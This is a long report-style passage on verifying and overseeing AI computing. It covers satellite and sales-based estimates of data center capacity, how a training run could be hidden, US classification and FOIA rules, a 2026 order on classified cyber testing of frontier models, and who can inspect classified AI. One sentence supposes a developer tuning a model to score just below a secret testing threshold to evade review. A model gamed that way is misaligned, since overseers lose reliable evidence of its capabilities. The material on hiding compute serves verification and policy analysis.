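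Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design poses a different problem because it has no obvious fans outside, even though such a data center can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

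### A worked example in Abilene, Texas

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has eight buildings, and Epoch AI has unusually good information about it. Workers began clearing land in 2024. By late June 2025 the first building had its chillers, the units that cool the water. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates that building's opening to around September 26, 2025. An image from that day shows it finished, with cars parked neatly beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surround the second building. Four days later the site's developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase was live.

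The researchers had six estimates of the total power of one building, including cooling. Some came from company reports and others from the models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The computers account for 103 megawatts of that. They use NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, each of which draws about 1.8 kilowatts with its share of the server. With an IT overhead of 1.14, the second formula gives:

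103,000 kilowatts ÷ (1.8 kilowatts × 1.14) ≈ 50,000 chips

Each of these chips can do about as much 8-bit arithmetic as 2.5 H100s, so the building holds about 127,000 H100-equivalents. Eight such buildings total 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts, the figures in Epoch AI's register.

In September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, or exactly 103 per building. Crusoe had already reported 103 megawatts per building, so the match shows that the two companies' figures agree. It is weaker evidence that an outsider could have reached the same number from photographs. If Epoch AI had only its models, an error factor of 1.4 would turn 824 megawatts into a range of about 590 to 1,150.

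Epoch AI also inferred the status of the last two buildings at Abilene. In March 2026 the eighth building looked roughly as the third had about seven months before it opened, so Epoch AI assumes that the last two had both opened by November 1. If neither had, Abilene has a quarter less computing capacity than the register lists.

Land area is easier to measure than cooling but is a much weaker guide to computing power. Epoch AI traced the Abilene site on free satellite images and measured it at 3.5 square kilometers, which matches press reports. The first Colossus site covers 0.39 square kilometers. Abilene has about nine times as much land, but only about five times the computing power of the 200,000 chips at Colossus.

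### Checking companies' statements against images

Satellite images can also show that a company's public statements are wrong. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst compared satellite images of two data centers with what companies and officials had published about them. The analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's register, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch AI's methods.

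The first data center is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna planned a capacity of 100 megawatts. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the previous day supports this. In April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare earth, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." The company first promised to start operating by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

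The second is the original Colossus in Memphis. xAI's permits allowed 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones. Officials approved 15 permanent turbines that July, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The aerial photographs helped to change what the company did. They were taken from an airplane hired for the purpose, though a satellite could also have shown the turbines.

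The images were less useful for estimating the site's power. The analyst inferred that a new substation would supply about 150 megawatts because it was roughly the same size as a neighboring one, which the local utility had labeled as 150 megawatts on a map. Without that label, the comparison would not have given a figure in megawatts. The utility had announced the same capacity for the new substation. Epoch AI's calculations from the cooling equipment gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300.

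The outside of a data center changes little once it opens. Cars in the parking lot suggest that staff are there, but don't show which chips are inside or how heavily the chips are used. The analyst also doubts that anyone could reliably find even a very large data center from images without some idea of where to look. Heat-sensing satellites might help, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared images as particularly promising for finding concealed sites. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists study leaves thermal images to later research.

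### Evidence from sales, power, suppliers and workers

Chip sales leave a record long before the chips reach a building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number sold from company earnings, analysts' reports and prices. NVIDIA earned $102.3 billion from computing hardware for data centers in its fiscal year 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data. At a hypothetical average price of $30,000, that would be about 3.4 million chips. Epoch AI's actual calculation treats each type of chip separately, and most of the results are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

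Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI had also traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, but it isn't evidence that one exists, because the chips could be spread among many small buyers.

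Ownership records also do not show who rents the chips. If an agency rents chips from Amazon, the records list only Amazon.

Electricity use is also evidence, because a data center draws a large and nearly constant load day and night, unlike an office. However, outsiders rarely see a customer's meter readings, and some other businesses have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and that some of them reach 500 megawatts. A utility could probably tell a mine from an AI cluster by asking the customer, but a foreign analyst with only the total load could not.

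Suppliers often advertise their work. An architecture and engineering firm published the floor area of the main Colossus building, and a contractor's profile of the Abilene project describes its substations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that suppliers' confidential documents could help expose an undeclared site, because data centers need many specialized parts besides chips. It also acknowledges that a well-hidden site with strong operational security would be hard to find through open sources and similar methods.

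A large project also involves many people. Abilene had about 3,000 workers from several organizations on site in July 2025, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that this makes the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project misleading. The Manhattan Project employed far more people and still kept its purpose from the public, but there were no satellites then to photograph its factories.

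In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective because they can be used to check many kinds of claims. For example, a worker may know which model a cluster is training, which can't be learned by counting chillers or chips.

### The computing that is missing from the map

Public datasets now cover much more of the world's AI computing than the 10 to 20 percent that Pilz and colleagues had found by March 2025. In November 2025, Epoch AI launched its register with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of all AI compute delivered to customers by then, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put the register's coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, so the register may or may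 not include most of the world's AI computing.

Much of the gap has an ordinary explanation. Epoch AI mostly starts with the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. The many data centers under 100 megawatts get less press coverage and are harder to find.

Pilz and colleagues covered some chips much better than others. They accounted for 20 to 37 percent of NVIDIA's H100s but less than 4 percent of the chips Google designs for itself. Google had used those chips internally and published little about where it installed them. They covered about 2 percent of the chips NVIDIA designed for sale in China. Some of the owners of those chips probably kept quiet deliberately, perhaps to avoid the attention of US regulators.

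Some of the missing capacity must belong to well-known companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that share still holds, they would own 25 of the 54 percentage points missing from the register even if they also owned every site on it. Their actual part of the gap is larger, because the register includes other owners, such as SpaceXAI.

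None of this rules out a secret cluster. Epoch AI calculates the world total from chip sales, so a classified machine with NVIDIA chips would count toward the total but be missing from the map. The same is true of an ordinary Google building that nobody has looked up yet, so the coverage figure can't be used to tell how much of the missing capacity is secret.

### Chips and megawatts for a training run

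The size of a training run determines how large a site someone would have to hide. By the earlier formula, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. A standard NVIDIA server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so that run needs:

32,500 × 1.3 kilowatts ≈ 42 megawatts

The table gives rounded results for runs of other sizes. The costs use Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of computer power, which includes the chips, buildings and land.

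| Training compute | Chip | Chips needed for 90 days | Power for computers | Cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | H100 | 330 | 0.4 MW | $16 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | H100 | 3,300 | 4 MW | $160 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | H100 | 33,000 | 42 MW | $1.6 billion |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | H100 | 160,000 | 210 MW | $8 billion |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Blackwell | 64,000 | 130 MW | $5 billion |

The smallest run matches the limit above which one proposed treaty would ban all training. Developers' duties begin at 10^25 FLOP under European Union law and at 10^26 under California law. The largest run is about the size of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. For the newer chip, Blackwell, the calculation uses the first building at Abilene, where 50,000 chips draw 103 megawatts. Each Blackwell chip needs more power than an H100 but does about 2.5 times the work, which cuts the power needed for the same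 training run by more than a third.

Cooling adds to these figures, but this is partly offset because servers rarely draw their maximum power. Colossus used about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip with everything included. At that rate, the Grok 4-sized run on H100s would need about 240 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centers are easy to detect down to about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. A data center of that size usually needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, but its building may cover only 2,000 square meters. Few buildings that small have a cooling tower. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A one-megawatt data center can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1-megawatt one fits in a 12-meter container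 with no distinctive cooling outside.

The evidence for a limit of exactly 10 megawatts is thin and comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a search of a whole country would turn up many false alarms, and the Federation of American Scientists' analyst was less confident about finding sites from scratch.

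A 10^25 FLOP training run, which draws 4 megawatts, could go unnoticed among ordinary data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 megawatts. At 10^26 FLOP, the site would probably be visible but easy to mistake for something else. The same estimate gives 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, most of which are not used to train frontier models.

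A training run the size of Grok 4's is much harder to hide. On H100s, it would need more power than the average site on Epoch AI's register, which has about 157 megawatts for its computers. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants would probably find such a site, even if the public did not. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government would have difficulty hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule it out.

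Finding the building would still not reveal the task or the model. In 90 days, Abilene could perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for six training runs the size of Grok 4's. The site would look the same from above if OpenAI used all that compute to answer ChatGPT users' questions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute leading developers use for research, training and inference, but only for each company as a whole, so they can't show what runs in a particular building.

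Running a finished model is far easier to hide than training one. About 120 H100s could serve 100,000 government users and would draw about 160 kilowatts, no more than many commercial buildings. Satellite images are therefore almost useless for finding a classified AI service or for showing that an agency does not have one.

### Smaller sites, better efficiency and military power

Someone could divide a large training run among several sites. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have already trained large models on chips at more than one campus. If the Grok 4-sized run were split equally among ten sites, each would need about 21 megawatts, still above the 10-megawatt limit. Using more, smaller sites could bring each one below the limit, but it would also add connections between sites where the training could fail.

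Dividing the run does not reduce the number of chips someone has to buy. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. A single company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the special memory they need. But current sales figures are too imprecise to reveal hidden chips on their own, since 160,000 chips would be only about a sixth of the million that may be unaccounted for.

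Better efficiency is a more serious objection to the claim that training is hard to hide. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model, which its developer places only months behind the frontier, could be pretrained on about 3,100 H100s drawing 4 megawatts. The whole project needed more hardware, since it also included experiments and later stages of training. Even so, a model close to the frontier may not require a conspicuous site. The claim applies to the largest current runs, and each improvement in chips or methods makes it easier to hide the training of a model of any given ability.

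A military site could have its own power supply, which would keep it out of a utility's records, and its permits might not be public. It would still release heat, and its chips would still come from the same few factories. Investigators would then have to rely more on images, sales data and testimony from people who had worked there.

An agency may not need a hidden site, because it can rent part of a large commercial data center, as US agencies already do for classified work. Someone who counted the chillers could estimate the site's total capacity but not the agency's share.

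## How classification hides computing, models and the tests applied to them

An outsider needs an agency's records to learn what the agency does with its share of a commercial data center. US secrecy rules determine who can see those records. The same rules now also cover some of the tests the government gives to AI models that companies plan to sell.

### Who can classify information and who can release it

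Most US government secrets fall under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An official can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The information must also concern one of eight listed subjects, such as military plans or the capabilities of systems related to national security, and the official must be able to describe the harm that disclosure would do. Expected "damage" makes information Confidential, "serious damage" makes it Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" makes it Top Secret.

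Under the ownership condition, the government ordinarily can't classify o3 just because it is powerful, since OpenAI trained the model with its own money. The government can still classify the questions its staff ask the model and the results of its own tests.

Restricted Data is secret even if no official decides to classify it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of nuclear material is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Lawyers call such information "born secret." If o3 on Venado generated a new design for a weapon component, its output could be Restricted Data immediately.

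A special access program limits access to people on a closed list, in addition to the ordinary clearance rules. Officials can create one only if they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the usual protections are not enough. The government does not acknowledge that some of these programs exist. An agency that wanted to keep a cluster's existence secret would probably put it in one of these unacknowledged programs.

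Accredited secure rooms, called SCIFs, protect information that is already secret, but the rooms themselves can be publicly known. CoreWeave, for example, announced that it would install AI servers in accredited data centers.

| | Who decides | Who may know | When the information can be released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | Officials with authority from the president or an agency head | People with a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know | On a date or event the official sets, normally within 25 years, though some records stay secret for 50 years or more |
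| Restricted Data | Congress, through the definition in the Atomic Energy Act | People with a suitable clearance and a need to know | Only when the Department of Energy, sometimes with the Pentagon, finds that release poses no undue risk |
| Special access program | One of six senior officials, including the secretaries of defense and energy | People on the program's list | Under the rules for the underlying information (officials review the program itself every year) |
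| Accredited secure room | An accrediting official from an intelligence agency | People approved for the information inside | Under the rules for the underlying information |

An agency that classified a record of a model's errors in 2026 might not have to release it for 25 years, which is a long time in AI. Anyone can ask for an earlier review, and the 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment. But such a motive is hard to prove without seeing the classified information.

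### What is public about El Capitan

The name, maker, chips and speed of El Capitan, the weapons supercomputer at Livermore, are all public, which is typical under these rules. NNSA has little reason to hide these details. The Linpack test used to measure the machine's speed reveals nothing about nuclear weapons, and a fast supercomputer is good publicity for a country that no longer conducts explosive nuclear tests.

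The inputs and results of a weapons calculation are likely to be Restricted Data. A list of the machine's jobs could also be sensitive, because a sudden run of calculations about one warhead might suggest a problem with it. The 2009 order lets officials classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether an unpublished number is classified or just hasn't been released. For example, disclosing the share of El Capitan's time that goes to AI would reveal nothing about the design of a warhead, so the number may be unclassified and NNSA may just not have published it.

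### What agencies can withhold from a records request

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and it must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. If the requester sues, the agency usually has to list each record it withheld and explain why, in a document called a Vaughn index.

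The law has nine exemptions. Four of them matter most here:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. A judge may read the records in private, but courts usually defer to an agency's account of the harm.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The Atomic Energy Act protects Restricted Data, for example, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government.
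- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that an agency got from someone outside the government. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2019, information can qualify if its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do so too, even without proof that release would do the business substantial harm.
- Exemption 5 covers legal advice, internal deliberation and communications with the president.

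If the existence of a record is classified, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has one. This is called a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. An agency could respond this way to a request about a secret cluster, leaving the requester without even a list of withheld documents.

The exemptions overlap when a company's model runs on a government network. If someone requests the Pentagon's report on its tests of a commercial model, the test questions may be classified, and the model's size is probably the company's secret. In tests at a nuclear laboratory, the model's answers might contain Restricted Data. An agency needs only one valid exemption to withhold a passage, so the requester has to defeat every exemption the agency claims for it.

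Even if the report were declassified, the agency would have to warn the company before releasing its business secrets, and the company could sue to block the release. Conversely, a company willing to publish its model's scores could not do so if the government had classified them. FOIA does not cover records that only the company holds.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's order on advanced AI extended classification to pre-release testing of commercial models. It mainly concerns hacking. According to a summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), advanced models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human input.

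*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to do two things.

They first had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to compare models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." Coverage therefore depends on how well a model can hack, not on how much compute its developer used to train it.

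The agencies then had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model is covered, help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. The general public may wait longer. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

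The order gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA right after a passage about both setting the threshold and sharing assessments with developers, so it is unclear which decision the phrase refers to. It probably means that the director decides which models are covered. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), written about reports that the federal AI testing center had been told to stop publishing its findings, takes it to mean that the director decides when to share assessments. On either reading, a developer has no right to see its own model's result, because the agencies share assessments only "as appropriate."

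The order also bars using its testing provisions to create a mandatory license or permit for new models, but officials can still control releases under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend worldwide access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). The department later restored access to Mythos 5 for selected partners and lifted the controls on June 30. After that episode, a developer might not feel free to refuse to join the voluntary framework, even though it legally can.

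### A threshold that outsiders can't check

The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that it expected the definition of a covered model to be a focus of agency rulemaking. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal and the public comments on it. Instead, the government classified both the benchmark and the threshold, according to The Next Web. The order's text requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process.

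If a classified benchmark had 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60, a developer that didn't know the tasks or the threshold couldn't work out whether its model was covered and would have to ask. Its competitors couldn't check that the government held everyone to the same score, and the public couldn't judge whether 60 was so high that it missed dangerous models. If officials lowered the threshold to 40 to catch a company they disliked, nobody outside the process would see the change. There is no public evidence that officials have done anything like this.

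California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute is public, so anyone with an estimate of a model's compute can apply it. But compute predicts hacking ability less accurately than a good test would. The federal approach may identify dangerous models more accurately, though it also makes mistakes and favoritism harder to detect.

### The withheld framework

On August 3, 2026, a White House official announced that the framework had been completed by its deadline. The White House would not reveal its contents or say when companies would start using it, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Officials discussed the framework with AI companies on August 4. Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, reported that it was still unclear whether the text was final.

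The government had begun getting early access to models before then. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave the government early access to a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, filed a FOIA request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It asked similar questions about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government set up under the same order to coordinate fixes for software flaws. On September 1 it sued four federal bodies in Washington. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) also covers the suit.

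Protect Democracy narrowed its request in mid-September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but that the administration then declined to produce key documents. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied on behalf of all four defendants. It had found 30 records, with 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the letter and its index:

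| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and a letter to AI labs identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

This index shows that the government was clearing partners for early access to a covered model by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. The government also treats a draft order from May as the record that explains its legal authority. The index doesn't name the models or the companies, or list any terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

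The government has stronger grounds for withholding some records than others. It argues that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which companies submitted for national security purposes. That is a plausible use of Exemption 4. Exemption 5 also fits a draft order that contains legal discussion.

The case for withholding the framework is less clear. Courts generally don't let agencies use the protection for internal deliberation to hide rules they apply. The government also claims the privilege for presidential communications, which is harder to overcome. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that privilege and ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development. The cybersecurity law behind the Exemption 3 claim mainly protects threat information that companies share, so it does not clearly cover a seven-page policy written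 by officials.

The outcome may therefore depend on Exemption 1. The government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security," a phrase that doesn't exactly match the definition of any of the three classification levels. If a judge accepts that officials properly classified the whole framework, the weaknesses in the other claims won't matter.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and no later ruling appears to be public. The framework remains secret, and no court is known to have tested the government's stated reasons for withholding it.

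### What the Pentagon contracts revealed

The Intercept obtained much more through another FOIA lawsuit, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It received over 400 pages on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It needed a lawsuit partly because of how the Pentagon buys AI. Jack Poulson explains that the department favors contracts called Other Transaction Agreements, which are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the public database of federal spending.

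The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes cooperation that went well beyond selling software. All four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. In return, they could receive test data for military tasks and briefings on operations and threats. They were also expected to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called this a conflict of interest and argued for independent assessment.

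An OpenAI amendment dated February 27, 2026 covers work on classified networks. It allows the company's engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. It also blacked out later additions to what the companies must deliver, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

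The documents for Google and xAI contain no oversight section. That doesn't show the two companies accepted less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

The most disputed passage requests an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates," meaning one that would rarely turn down a military user. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the passage appears in a contract version labeled P00003. OpenAI replied that this version was an early draft, that the company had rejected the clause and that the final agreement does not include it.

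The Pentagon clearly wanted such a clause, but whether OpenAI ever agreed to it is unresolved. Some evidence suggests that it did. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, none of the documents was marked as a draft, and a paper both parties signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with the same label. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. But OpenAI's denial is specific, and the parties could have revised the text before signing without changing its label. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its account with some care.

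OpenAI says its signed agreement bars using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. A reader of the released pages can't check how those limits are enforced, or learn which tasks soldiers give the model and how often it makes mistakes.

FOIA is also slow. Adam Marshall writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that the federal backlog reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer even a simple request. By the time an agency releases a contract for a model, it may already have replaced that model.

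### The argument over secret tests

The White House argues that parts of its evaluation process must stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer could train its model on published questions, and a high score would then mean little. Questions based on real software flaws could also help attackers or show them which methods the NSA already knows.

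Whether to keep the exact threshold secret is harder to decide. A developer that knew the threshold could adjust a model to score just below it and avoid review. But developers need to know roughly where it is to plan releases, and the public needs some idea of it to judge whether the government is being fair.

Critics reply that the government is hiding far more than the tests. Protect Democracy wants to know what the framework requires, who takes part and what law supports it, and didn't ask for the benchmark questions. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. Allen also points to the administration's record of retaliating against AI companies. Allen's claim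 that the process has no legal authority goes further than the public evidence supports, since an agency may not need a new law to accept voluntary cooperation. But the public can't settle that question while the government's legal reasoning is secret.

Complaints about secrecy predate the framework. When the Pentagon made its 2025 agreements, DefenseScoop asked whether and how the Pentagon had checked the four companies' models for safety beforehand, and did not get a full answer. An agency can confirm that it tested a model without publishing any of the test questions. The Brennan Center argues more broadly that there has been minimal transparency around military AI.

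The critics have the better argument about the framework's basic procedures. The June order already disclosed the 30-day limit and the NSA's role, so it is hard to see why every further detail about the process would endanger the country. A White House spokesperson further weakened the security argument by telling reporters, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them." The remark suggests that officials were withholding some information for reasons other than classification. In October, the government maintained that it could not safely separate and release any part of the 60 pages.

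## Who can inspect classified AI

Protect Democracy asked for records of the government's AI testing framework and received none of the 60 pages. Members of Congress, inspectors general, auditors and judges have stronger rights of access and can often read classified records. But to oversee a program, they also have to know it exists, have the skill to judge its AI, and be free to report a problem to someone who can act.

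| Overseer | Right to classified information | Technical staff | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Broad, but only leaders may hear about the most sensitive programs | Small staffs with few AI specialists | Unclassified hearings and reports |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all records of their own agency | Mostly auditors and investigators | Unclassified versions of reports |
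| Government Accountability Office | Broad, but weak for intelligence work | A science and technology team | Unclassified versions of reports |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Records on counterterrorism from any agency | A few technologists | Unclassified reports |
| Courts | Records relevant to a case | None of their own, though judges can appoint experts | Rulings, sometimes with passages removed |
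| Federal AI testing center | No general right to inspect agencies' systems | AI researchers | Nothing on model assessments since June 2026, on reported White House orders |

### Congress

The National Security Act of 1947 requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Committee members don't need security clearances, but their aides do. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president can limit the first notice to eight congressional leaders.

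The armed services and appropriations committees oversee the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons agency. They receive reports on special access programs, but for some of these the defense secretary can restrict the details to each committee's chair and senior minority member, which withholds them from most members and most of the aides who might understand the technology. The appropriations committees can also attach conditions to an agency's funding, including its classified funding.

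These notices generally concern programs, operations and budget lines, and a new AI model may not count as any of them. Los Alamos installed o3 on a supercomputer it already owned, and the Pentagon replaced Claude inside Maven, an existing system. Either change could pass as a software update to a program Congress had already approved. A committee could therefore receive every notice the law requires without learning which model an agency uses.

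Congress also has little technical help of its own. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on science and engineering. Committees now rely on small staffs, visiting fellows and the Government Accountability Office.

In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who both serve on armed services committees, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the Pentagon office that independently tests major weapons, which had removed all its public reports from its website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to post the annual reports it sends to Congress. Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to open the reports.

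A defense official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the cuts to the office. After a memo from Hegseth in May 2025, the office lost about 74 percent of its staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget. Those cuts may harm oversight more than the closed website does, because if the office doesn't carry out a test, even members with full access have no results to review.

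### Inspectors general, auditors and the privacy board

Inspectors general investigate waste, abuse and lawbreaking within their own agencies. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them access to nearly all of their agencies' records, so the Energy Department's inspector general could examine how Los Alamos uses o3. The defense secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect certain secrets, but must explain the decision to Congress.

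President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including those for defense and energy. In September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials. The offices kept their legal powers, but their staff now know that a critical report could get the next inspector general dismissed.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress and has had a science and technology team since 2019. It can usually sue an agency that refuses to hand over records, but not for records of foreign intelligence activities. In July 2025 the GAO reported that the number of generative AI uses at selected agencies had grown from 32 to 282 in a year. The count came from inventories that leave out national security systems, so it doesn't show how much AI runs on classified networks.

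In 2025, House appropriators proposed cutting the GAO's budget by about half, but Congress kept it level. The GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, finished his 15-year term that December, and an acting head took over.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can examine classified counterterrorism programs at any agency. It could review an AI system that picks out suspected terrorists, but not one that helps design warheads. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum. One of the three, Edward Felten, is a computer scientist, so the board also lost technical knowledge. Its staff still published a review of facial recognition at airports that year.

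### Courts

Judges see classified AI only when someone brings a case. They don't need clearances and can read secret records in private. The government can ask them to exclude evidence as a state secret, which sometimes ends the case. A person who sues must also show an injury, which is hard when the use of AI is secret. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

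Anthropic didn't have that problem, because the Pentagon had told the company that it was a supply chain risk. The two resulting cases revealed a good deal about how Claude reaches classified networks. But the judges had to decide whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, so their rulings don't include figures on how often Claude made mistakes in intelligence work.

### The rules of 2024 and their replacement

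An overseer can work faster with a written list of what an agency may not do. President Biden provided one in his memorandum of October 24, 2024 on national security AI (Covington, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The details were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

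The framework banned nine uses. Some of the bans repeated existing law, such as the one on unlawfully suppressing free speech. Others went further. For example, agencies could not:

- infer a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without a clear warning
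- remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

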